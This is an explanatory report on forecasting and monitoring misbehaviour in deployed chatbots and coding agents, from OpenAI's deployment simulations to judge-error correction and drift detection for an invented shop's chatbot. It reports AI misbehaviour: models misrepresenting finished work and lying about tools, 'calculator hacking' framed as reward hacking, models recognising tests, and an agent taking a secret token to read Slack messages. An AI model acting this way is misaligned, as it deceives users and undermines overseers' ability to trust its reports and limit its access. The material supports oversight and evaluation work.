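The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made forecasts for the last three. They tracked 20 kinds of fault, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

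None of the 20 categories covers ordinary hallucination or compares how the model treats different groups of people. The category "fabricated facts" includes only statements that the model's own written reasoning indicates are untrue, and most hallucinations come with no such sign. These results therefore don't show how well the method would forecast hallucination or bias, although OpenAI says it could forecast any property of a model's replies. The same judge counts failures before and after release, so a forecast can match the later figure even if the judge is wrong both times.

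### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 faults, giving 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

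Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, on which every model had a perfect score, so the test could not register a change. This is a real weakness in the test. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to nine correct predictions out of ten against the hard prompts' seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight.

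Across all 20 faults and three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some faults are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance a prediction that the simulation would beat this simple guess of no change for GPT-5.4. It didn't. They scored each forecast with the formula

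−[k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)] / n

where p is the forecast rate and k is the number of faulty replies among n real ones. The score is higher, and therefore worse, the less probable the forecast made the actual count. Errors on common faults cost the most. The table gives seven of the 20 faults, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
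| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation beat the guess on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse, largely because of three faults. It forecast the jump in lying about tools almost exactly, but roughly cancelled that gain by forecasting less than half the real rate of fabricated facts. It also did worse than the guess on calculator hacking, which was enough to make its average worse.

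The simulation beat a guess of no change on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. OpenAI stresses the first figure because large changes matter most when deciding on a release. But a guess of no change is bound to be wrong on faults chosen because their rates changed, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be.

The figures above come from the team's second set of forecasts. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these beat neither the guess of no change nor the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It then found two errors in the figures it was comparing against, both of which had made the simulation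 look more accurate than it was. With these corrected, the simulation still estimated rates better than the hard prompts for six of nine faults (p = 0.047), though Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. A user might think the answer came from a source. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the team knows of in ChatGPT over these releases.

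Williams and colleagues simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact and found that their automated search would have caught one fault, calculator hacking, before release. This is encouraging because a new model can show a new fault even when answering old conversations. However, the team already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the simulation, and the fault was common in GPT-5.1. They call the result limited evidence that the search would catch other faults.

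The same fault caused the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, where the actual rate was 21 times the predicted one. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast instead would have been off by a factor of about three.

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated conditions differ from those of the real product. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. This kept the model and the mix of conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining gap, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold.

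The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be better, since engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still called the method experimental and its biases "sometimes significant".

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

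If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced this problem when testing GPT-6 Astra. The model mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way.

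Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. One monitor checked whether the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as intended. A second monitor looked for any reasoning about grading or oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

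| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100.00% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

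The simulation matches real use closely partly because each simulated transcript is a real conversation with a new last reply. The 26.80 per cent figure comes mostly from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied some 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts and had a rate of 43.68 per cent. In 13 of the other 14 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested at a rate of 4 per cent or lower, even though a copy of the same model could nearly always tell when asked.

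### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, since it might cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. Instead, a second language model simulates the tools' results.

The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents. The model simulating the tools had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time in which it could run commands, past tool results, and some network services on a read-only basis. To check realism, a judge model compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool model had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it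 had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, the comparable figure reached only 32.8 per cent, but there the auditor had to invent the whole conversation.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. In September 2026 it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's transcripts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of the flagged Astra transcripts, an employee had asked for an investigation into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

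Both counts come from simulation, so they are better evidence for the comparison, that Astra misbehaves less than Sol, than for how often either model misbehaves in use. Astra also showed more evaluation awareness, which its reasoning mentioned in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded all tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, though this check too misses awareness that a model doesn't state.

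### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Without access to ChatGPT's private conversations, outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the fault rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

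For the three newest models, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. In the main paper's version of the comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With errors this large, the forecasts are useful for spotting a fault that has become ten times as common, but not one that has doubled.

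WildChat did much worse on six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these faults as for the others. That figure must come from a different calculation, because the overall average could hardly be near three if it included errors so large. It is still plausible that WildChat does worse on these faults, because about two thirds of its conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting.

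An outsider usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for deception and similar faults from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it showed doubt.

Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that stages elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these models almost identically, agreeing on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

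This is surprising, since few WildChat users were giving a model the chance to deceive its overseers. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also tend to behave well in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday failings, such as hallucination or giving in too easily to requests, in which case neither ranking reveals much about high-stakes behaviour. Release dates could also explain part of the agreement if newer models do better on both tests. A comparison using only Petri's most serious scenarios would help to distinguish between these explanations.

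The judge may also have favoured models from its own company, OpenAI. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

OpenAI produced all of these accuracy figures using its own judges and traffic that nobody else can inspect. Other researchers can replay WildChat with any model they can access, but only the model's developer can compare the results with real use.

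### Faults that the simulation misses

A simulation finds only the faults that appear in its sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one fault in 200,000 messages. Sampling more heavily from risky conversations, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, might extend that limit to rarer faults.

New kinds of fault are harder to predict, because the search must also identify them as faults. For GPT-5.4, the team calculated that it would detect any new fault that occurs in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the search detects every fault that appears at least ten times. A test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gives some reason for caution. OpenAI removed the description of each known fault from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on serious cases of that fault. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of them at level 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, but it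 rated fewer than half at level 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4.

Old conversations also can't contain uses that don't exist yet. If the shop lets its new chatbot change delivery addresses, no customer in last month's records will have asked it to. The way people use a chatbot changes even without a new product. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical fault varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may have caused some of this. They now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

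The forecasts for ChatGPT also exclude much of its traffic. The researchers left out business customers on the Enterprise plan, requests through the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive matters than other users.

Finally, the simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, the team simulated several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in its estimates. Single replies would probably have been enough to reveal the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, if someone had been looking for it. They are less suited to detecting a fault that builds up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot for company, because the earlier conversation in the simulation was with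 the old model. The forecast rate of emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 was a third of the real rate. This would be expected if the new model's own earlier replies contribute to reliance, but unrealistic simulated conditions could have caused the same error.

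## How is the failure rate of a live system measured, and a change in it detected?

The operator of a live system can measure its failure rate by grading a random sample of real conversations. A large enough sample is usually too large for people to grade, so a judge model grades most of it, and the operator must allow for the judge's mistakes. The operator also needs to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or its failure rate. This is difficult because the measured rate varies a little every day by chance and the judge can change too.

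The invented shop's chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a week, or nearly 2,900 a day. Suppose the shop wants to know how many contain a policy error like the false gift policy, meaning a statement about refunds, deliveries or prices that its own pages don't support. Each day, software picks 1,000 conversations at random. A judge model, acting as a hallucination detector, compares each one with the shop's pages and flags any in which it finds an error.

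### What to log and which conversations to grade

For each conversation, the shop should store the whole exchange, the system prompt, the model's name and version, the passages the search step fetched, and any tool calls with their results. Without the passages, nobody can tell whether the model invented a 60-day limit or copied it from an old page. The shop's policies change, so the log must include which version of them applied that day. It should also include the judge's version, instructions and verdict.

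Rao and colleagues report that operators struggle to combine such records when the parts of a system run on different machines, each with its own log. They also relay a warning that times and details of activity can identify a person even if a log contains no name. The shop should therefore limit who can read the conversations and how long it keeps them.

A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection. A targeted sample concentrates on conversations that are more likely to go wrong, so graders find more errors per hour, but the raw result overstates the failure rate. Suppose refund disputes make up 10 per cent of the shop's conversations, and 12 per cent of them contain a policy error, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is 3.9 per cent, but if the shop takes half its sample from refund disputes, 7.5 per cent of the sampled conversations will contain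 one.

The shop can recover the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its real share of conversations: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.9. To do this, it must know how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. That likelihood is unknown for conversations that an employee picked out because they looked odd, so the shop should leave them out of the calculation.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

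Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect and can come from any conversation. But most customers don't leave any, and one participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys. Unhappy customers are not necessarily the ones who got wrong answers. A customer wrongly told that a gift can be returned after 60 days may be pleased, while one correctly told that the 30-day limit has passed may press thumbs-down.

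Suppose 4 per cent of customers who get a policy error give a thumbs-down, and so do 1.5 per cent of everyone else. In a week with 780 faulty conversations, the shop receives about 31 thumbs-down ratings from the first group and 288 from the second, so nine in ten come from conversations without a policy error. Doubling the number of errors would raise the total by only 6 per cent, and moving the button somewhere more visible could easily have a larger effect.

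The shop should still read the complaints. A customer who asks for the 60-day refund they were promised reveals an error that a random sample might miss for weeks.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge flags 60 of the day's 1,000 conversations. To turn this into a failure rate, the shop needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags, here 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged, here 97 per cent. Some flags come from faulty conversations and some from sound ones:

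flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9 per cent. About 39 of the 1,000 conversations are faulty. The judge flags 31 of them, misses eight, and wrongly flags 29 of the 961 sound conversations. It classifies about 96 per cent of conversations correctly, but only about half of its flags are correct, because sound conversations are so much more common.

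Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for judge models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead writes it with the true positive rate, which is the sensitivity, and the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity.

The shop gets both figures by having people grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they checked only flagged conversations, they would find that about half the flags were right but would learn nothing about the eight errors the judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 39 faulty ones. If the judge had flagged 31 of those, its estimated sensitivity would be 79 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 89.

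When faults are rare, a small error in the judge's specificity, the share of sound conversations it correctly passes, changes the corrected rate more than a larger error in its sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 70 per cent instead of 80, the corrected rate would be 4.5 per cent instead of 3.9. If the specificity were 96 per cent instead of 97, it would be 2.6 per cent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of points made by different reviewers about scientific papers. The judge had labelled each pair as similar or not. In a human-graded sample, it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its specificity was therefore 97 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 91 to 99. A sample of that size would be too small to be useful to the shop, because a specificity of 91 per cent would imply more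 false flags than the total number the judge raised.

### How many conversations should people grade?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Let θ be the true rate, p the flagged rate among n conversations that the judge graded, q₁ the sensitivity, measured on m₁ faulty conversations, and q₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ sound ones. The variance is approximately

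[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Having the judge grade more conversations shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many conversations people have graded. If the shop can choose which conversations people grade, for example by drawing on a stock of known errors, the best mix under the formula is about ten sound conversations for every faulty one.

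The shop could also ignore the judge and use only the human grades. The table compares the options when people grade 1,000 random conversations and the judge grades another 7,000.

| Method | 95% margin around 3.9% |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±1.2 points |
| Judge's flagged rate, corrected with the formula above | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | ±1.3 points |
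| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | ±1.0 point |

The corrected judge does worse than people alone because the uncertainty about its specificity outweighs the benefit of the 7,000 extra conversations. This can also happen when faults are common. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. None of the seven corrected estimates had a lower variance than the same number of human grades alone. On an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate from a small judge did have a lower variance.

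*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a different way to use the same human grades. The judge's average is the first estimate, and the human-graded sample shows how far off it is. If the judge flags 6.0 per cent of the human-graded conversations and people find errors in 3.9 per cent, the judge's rate is 2.1 points too high. The shop subtracts those 2.1 points from the judge's rate on the other 7,000. The result can still be worse than human grades alone if the judge is poor, as the table shows.

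The tuned version, *PPI++* (2023), fixes this by giving the judge only as much weight as its accuracy justifies:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 7,000 − judge's rate on the 1,000)

For the shop, the best λ is about 0.45. Suppose the judge flags 7 per cent of the human-graded conversations but only 6 per cent of the others. The human-graded sample then probably contains more errors than usual by chance, so the method lowers the human rate by 0.45 percentage points. The adjustment makes the shop's 1,000 human grades as informative as about 1,500. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the sample size, and warns that treating the machine's grades as true makes the planned sample too small.

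Prediction-powered inference suits a quarterly estimate for which people grade a fresh sample, but it works less well for daily monitoring with old human grades. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of faulty outputs differs between the human-graded sample and the new data, which is the change that monitoring is meant to detect. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased then, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Uncertainty about those two figures also matters less when comparing one day with the next, because the same error affects both days.

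### When the correction fails

The judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The shop's judge scores 0.77. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one small model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's figures for only one of them could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

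The shop could make a similar mistake when it changes the chatbot's model. Suppose the new model makes as many policy errors as the old one, but its wordier replies lower the judge's specificity from 97 to 94 per cent. The judge now flags 8.9 per cent of conversations. If the shop keeps using the old specificity, it will conclude that the failure rate has risen to 7.6 per cent, almost double the true figure. To avoid this, people need to grade a new sample whenever the model changes.

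The correction cannot help if the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 generated conversations, the automated pass/fail check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A check that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

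The cause was mostly how the company had connected the parts. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule, regardless of the judge's scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected faults in 125. Of those notes, 114 concerned the order or its confirmation, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Many of these faults also depended on several turns, such as an order that the customer confirmed three messages after the agent proposed it. The shop's judge should therefore read whole conversations and have a category for every fault the shop wants to count.

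### Control charts

On an ordinary day, about 60 of the shop's 1,000 graded conversations (6 per cent) are flagged, but the number varies by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory inspection, sets a limit above which somebody should investigate. The standard deviation of the flagged rate is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. The limit is usually three standard deviations above the average, which here is 8.3 per cent. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, the flagged rate will exceed this limit about once in 500 days.

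If the true failure rate doubles from 3.9 to 7.8 per cent, the flagged rate rises to 9.0 per cent and the chart raises an alarm on about 80 per cent of days. If the true rate rises to 5 per cent, the flagged rate rises to only 6.9 per cent and the chart raises an alarm on about 4 per cent of days. That alarm would take 25 days on average, during which about 800 extra customers would get a wrong answer.

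Combining data from several days makes small changes easier to detect. A weekly chart based on 7,000 conversations has its limit at 6.9 per cent, so it would catch the same rise in about half of weeks. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, reacts faster. Each day, the shop subtracts 64 from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. With an alarm at 38, the chart would typically catch the rise in about nine days, and false alarms would be years apart.

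All these figures assume that the rate varies only by chance, but customers ask different things on Mondays and before Christmas. If such differences add a standard deviation of one percentage point, the daily chart will raise a false alarm about once a month. The shop should therefore set the limits from the variation it has seen over several ordinary months. It must also decide how large a rise it will act on, since Rao and colleagues found no agreed thresholds.

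Even a good chart will miss some faults. The false gift policy appears in one conversation in 1,000, so if it became three times as common, the flagged rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. To track an error this rare, the shop needs a separate count of conversations about gifts.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A team without a control chart might use an ordinary significance test to compare each day's failure rate with the baseline. At the usual 5 per cent level, such a test gives a false alarm on about one day in 20. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent.

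Testing for a change after every new grade can also cause false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a common version of this test on simulated streams of about 240 grades each, in which nothing had changed. It raised an alarm in 75 per cent of the streams built from one dataset and 67 per cent of those built from another. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that a p-value is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, which rules out using the results so far to decide whether to continue.

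Anytime-valid tests let an operator check the results as often as it likes. They work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each conversation that the share of conversations flagged has risen from 6 to 9 per cent. A flag multiplies the money by 0.09/0.06 = 1.5, and a conversation without a flag multiplies it by 0.91/0.94, or about 0.97. If the rate is still 6 per cent, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is exactly 1.

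Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The shop can therefore raise an alarm at £20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, however long it watches. If the flagged rate is 9 per cent from the start, the gambler typically reaches £20 after about 430 conversations, less than half a day's sample.

A change usually comes after a quiet period, when the gambler has already lost most of the money. After one ordinary day of 1,000 conversations, the gambler would typically have only a fifth of a penny left and would need most of another day to win back the losses. Methods called e-detectors deal with this by continually starting new bets. They guarantee a long average time between false alarms instead of a small chance of ever having one.

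*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents anytime-valid tests that flag a change in the inputs only when it harms the model's performance. These tests eventually require the correct answers, which are often never available for live systems. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, need fewer correct answers because they combine a few with many machine-made ones, as in prediction-powered inference.

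The guarantees hold only if the data meet the test's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) monitored forecasts of things like weather, traffic and electricity using a test that assumes the order of the observations doesn't matter. On artificial data that met this assumption, the test raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real data, with no errors added, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs. The software responded to each alarm by adjusting the forecasting model, and in one case this made a brief error 12 times as large.

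Successive forecasts depend on one another far more than different customers' conversations do, so the shop's monitor would probably do better. But a late delivery van can still cause 50 similar complaints in an afternoon. Before relying on any test, the shop should run it on several quiet months of past data and count the alarms. A person should also investigate each alarm before anyone changes the chatbot.

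### Stopping a single reply

Some monitors are designed to stop a bad reply while the model is still writing it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple design in which a second model scores each step and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using outputs already known to be good or bad. For example, with 199 good outputs and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, their basic rule allows at most nine of them to trigger an alarm.

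On mathematics problems, this design caught wrong solutions about halfway through. In the researchers' comparison, *E-valuator* (2025), a more complicated method based on betting tests, caught them later. The version of E-valuator that caught the most at strict limits also exceeded its allowed rate of false alarms on one of the two models tested.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. When the false-alarm rate was about 30 per cent, monitors using a specialised scoring model caught over 90 per cent of wrong solutions. Monitors using the writing model's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half. If the shop adds such a monitor, it should keep the blocked replies in its log and count them separately. Otherwise its failure rate will appear to fall even though the model makes as many errors as before.

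### Was it the customers, the chatbot or the judge?

Suppose the flagged rate jumps from 6 to 9 per cent and stays there. Customers may be asking harder questions, the chatbot may have changed, or the judge may have become stricter. Shops often rent both models from outside companies, which can update them without notice. The shop can tell the three causes apart if it has kept a fixed set of old conversations with human grades and a fixed list of standard questions.

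| What changed | Judge regrades the old conversations | Chatbot answers the standard questions again |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | Same grades | Similar replies |
| Chatbot | Same grades | Different replies |
| Judge | Different grades | Similar replies, possibly with different grades |

The shop should check the judge first, because a change in the judge can make replies to the standard questions look worse even when the replies are the same. Suppose the judge grades the old conversations almost as it did before, and the chatbot answers the standard questions as well as ever. The shop then checks what customers are asking and finds that a postal strike has raised the share of questions about late parcels from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge flags 24 per cent of those conversations and 5 per cent of all others, the same rates as before the strike. The change in the mix of questions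 therefore explains the whole rise. Even so, more customers are getting wrong answers, so the shop has good reason to improve the chatbot's answers about late parcels.

Li tested a way to check the judge continuously. After every five live items, the judge regraded one of 200 old items that people had already graded, and a betting test monitored the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades for changes. A second test monitored the live items. If both tests raised an alarm within a set distance of each other, the method attributed the change to the judge, because the chatbot can't affect the old items.

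When Li replaced the judge with a newer and slightly more lenient model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the system. This test was easy in one respect, because a more lenient judge can't make quality appear to fall, so Li also gave the judge stricter instructions. With the longest distance tested, 300 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in ten of 120 runs on the first dataset and none on the second.

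The judge has to regrade the old items often enough. In another test, Li used only 50 of them and regraded one for every 20 live items. On the first dataset, the method then wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the system, because the test on live items signaled a change long before the test on the old items had enough evidence.

### Choosing standard questions and comparing the answers

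A set of standard questions can mislead if they all have the same correct answer. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. But all 500 were prime. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither could tell the two apart. The model's behaviour had changed, which matters to anyone whose product depends on it, but its ability had not. A mixture of prime and composite numbers would have shown this. The shop's list should likewise include some returns that its policy allows and some that it doesn't.

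Because replies vary, the shop should ask each standard question many times and compare the spread of answers with the earlier spread. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose doing this with the total variation distance. For each answer, the shop takes the difference between that answer's old and new shares, ignoring the sign, then adds up the differences and halves the total. The result is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the chatbot used to answer "30 days" 96 times in 100 and "60 days" four times, and now gives those answers 85 and 15 times, the distance is 0.11. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also use a related measure with the same range, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

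The experiments compared answers to different prompts, but did not compare answers from different dates. Asked 50 times for the best album ever, a small Gemini model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 45 times and *Abbey Road* five times. When the prompt said that the user was American, the model chose *Abbey Road* 32 times out of 50, and the distance between the two sets of answers was 0.54. A distance can show that answers have changed, but not whether they have got worse.

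Small differences between samples may be due to chance. When describing their results, Garcia-Lorite and Merino treated a change of up to three answers in 50 as no change. But if a model consistently gives one answer 90 per cent of the time, two samples of 50 will differ by more than three answers about one time in four. A team tracking 100 such questions would get about 25 false alarms in every round, so it needs larger samples or a wider tolerance.

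The answers also have to be marked right or wrong correctly. In another of their experiments, the model had to classify a borrower who was a medium risk under the stated rules. Some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. These replies were marked wrong if only the first classification counted, but every reply to that prompt was right when read to the end.

A planned change of model calls for a new baseline, even if the model's name barely changes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive versions of each of four open models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one version to the next, compared with about 2.2 expected by chance, and 47.5 per cent of the changes were declines. Qwen's truthfulness score, for instance, rose from 42.5 to 51.3 per cent and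 then fell to 24.7.

The models were small, and most of the benchmarks were adapted versions with 200 questions each, so the size of the changes may not carry over to the large models that most chatbots use. But the shop can't assume that a new version will fail as often as the old one, or that the judge will grade it equally well. It should have people grade a fresh sample, then set new limits before restarting the chart.

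## How are hallucinations detected in live outputs?

The shop's judge model finds policy errors by comparing each conversation with the shop's own pages. That requires a trusted page, and nobody has one ready for many of the statements a general chatbot makes. Some detectors work without a source, either by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ, or by reading the numbers inside the model while it writes. Neither method looks anything up, so both can miss a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly.

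### Checking claims against a source

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer, "You can return the kettle within 60 days because it was a gift, and we'll refund the delivery charge." A checker first splits the reply into claims that can be true or false separately, in this case that gifts have a 60-day return limit and that the shop refunds delivery charges. It then looks for passages about each claim, either among those the chatbot used or through a new search. Finally, a model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.

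If the returns page allows 30 days for all returns and doesn't mention delivery charges, it contradicts the claim about gifts and doesn't support the claim about delivery charges. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. The shop should count them separately, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

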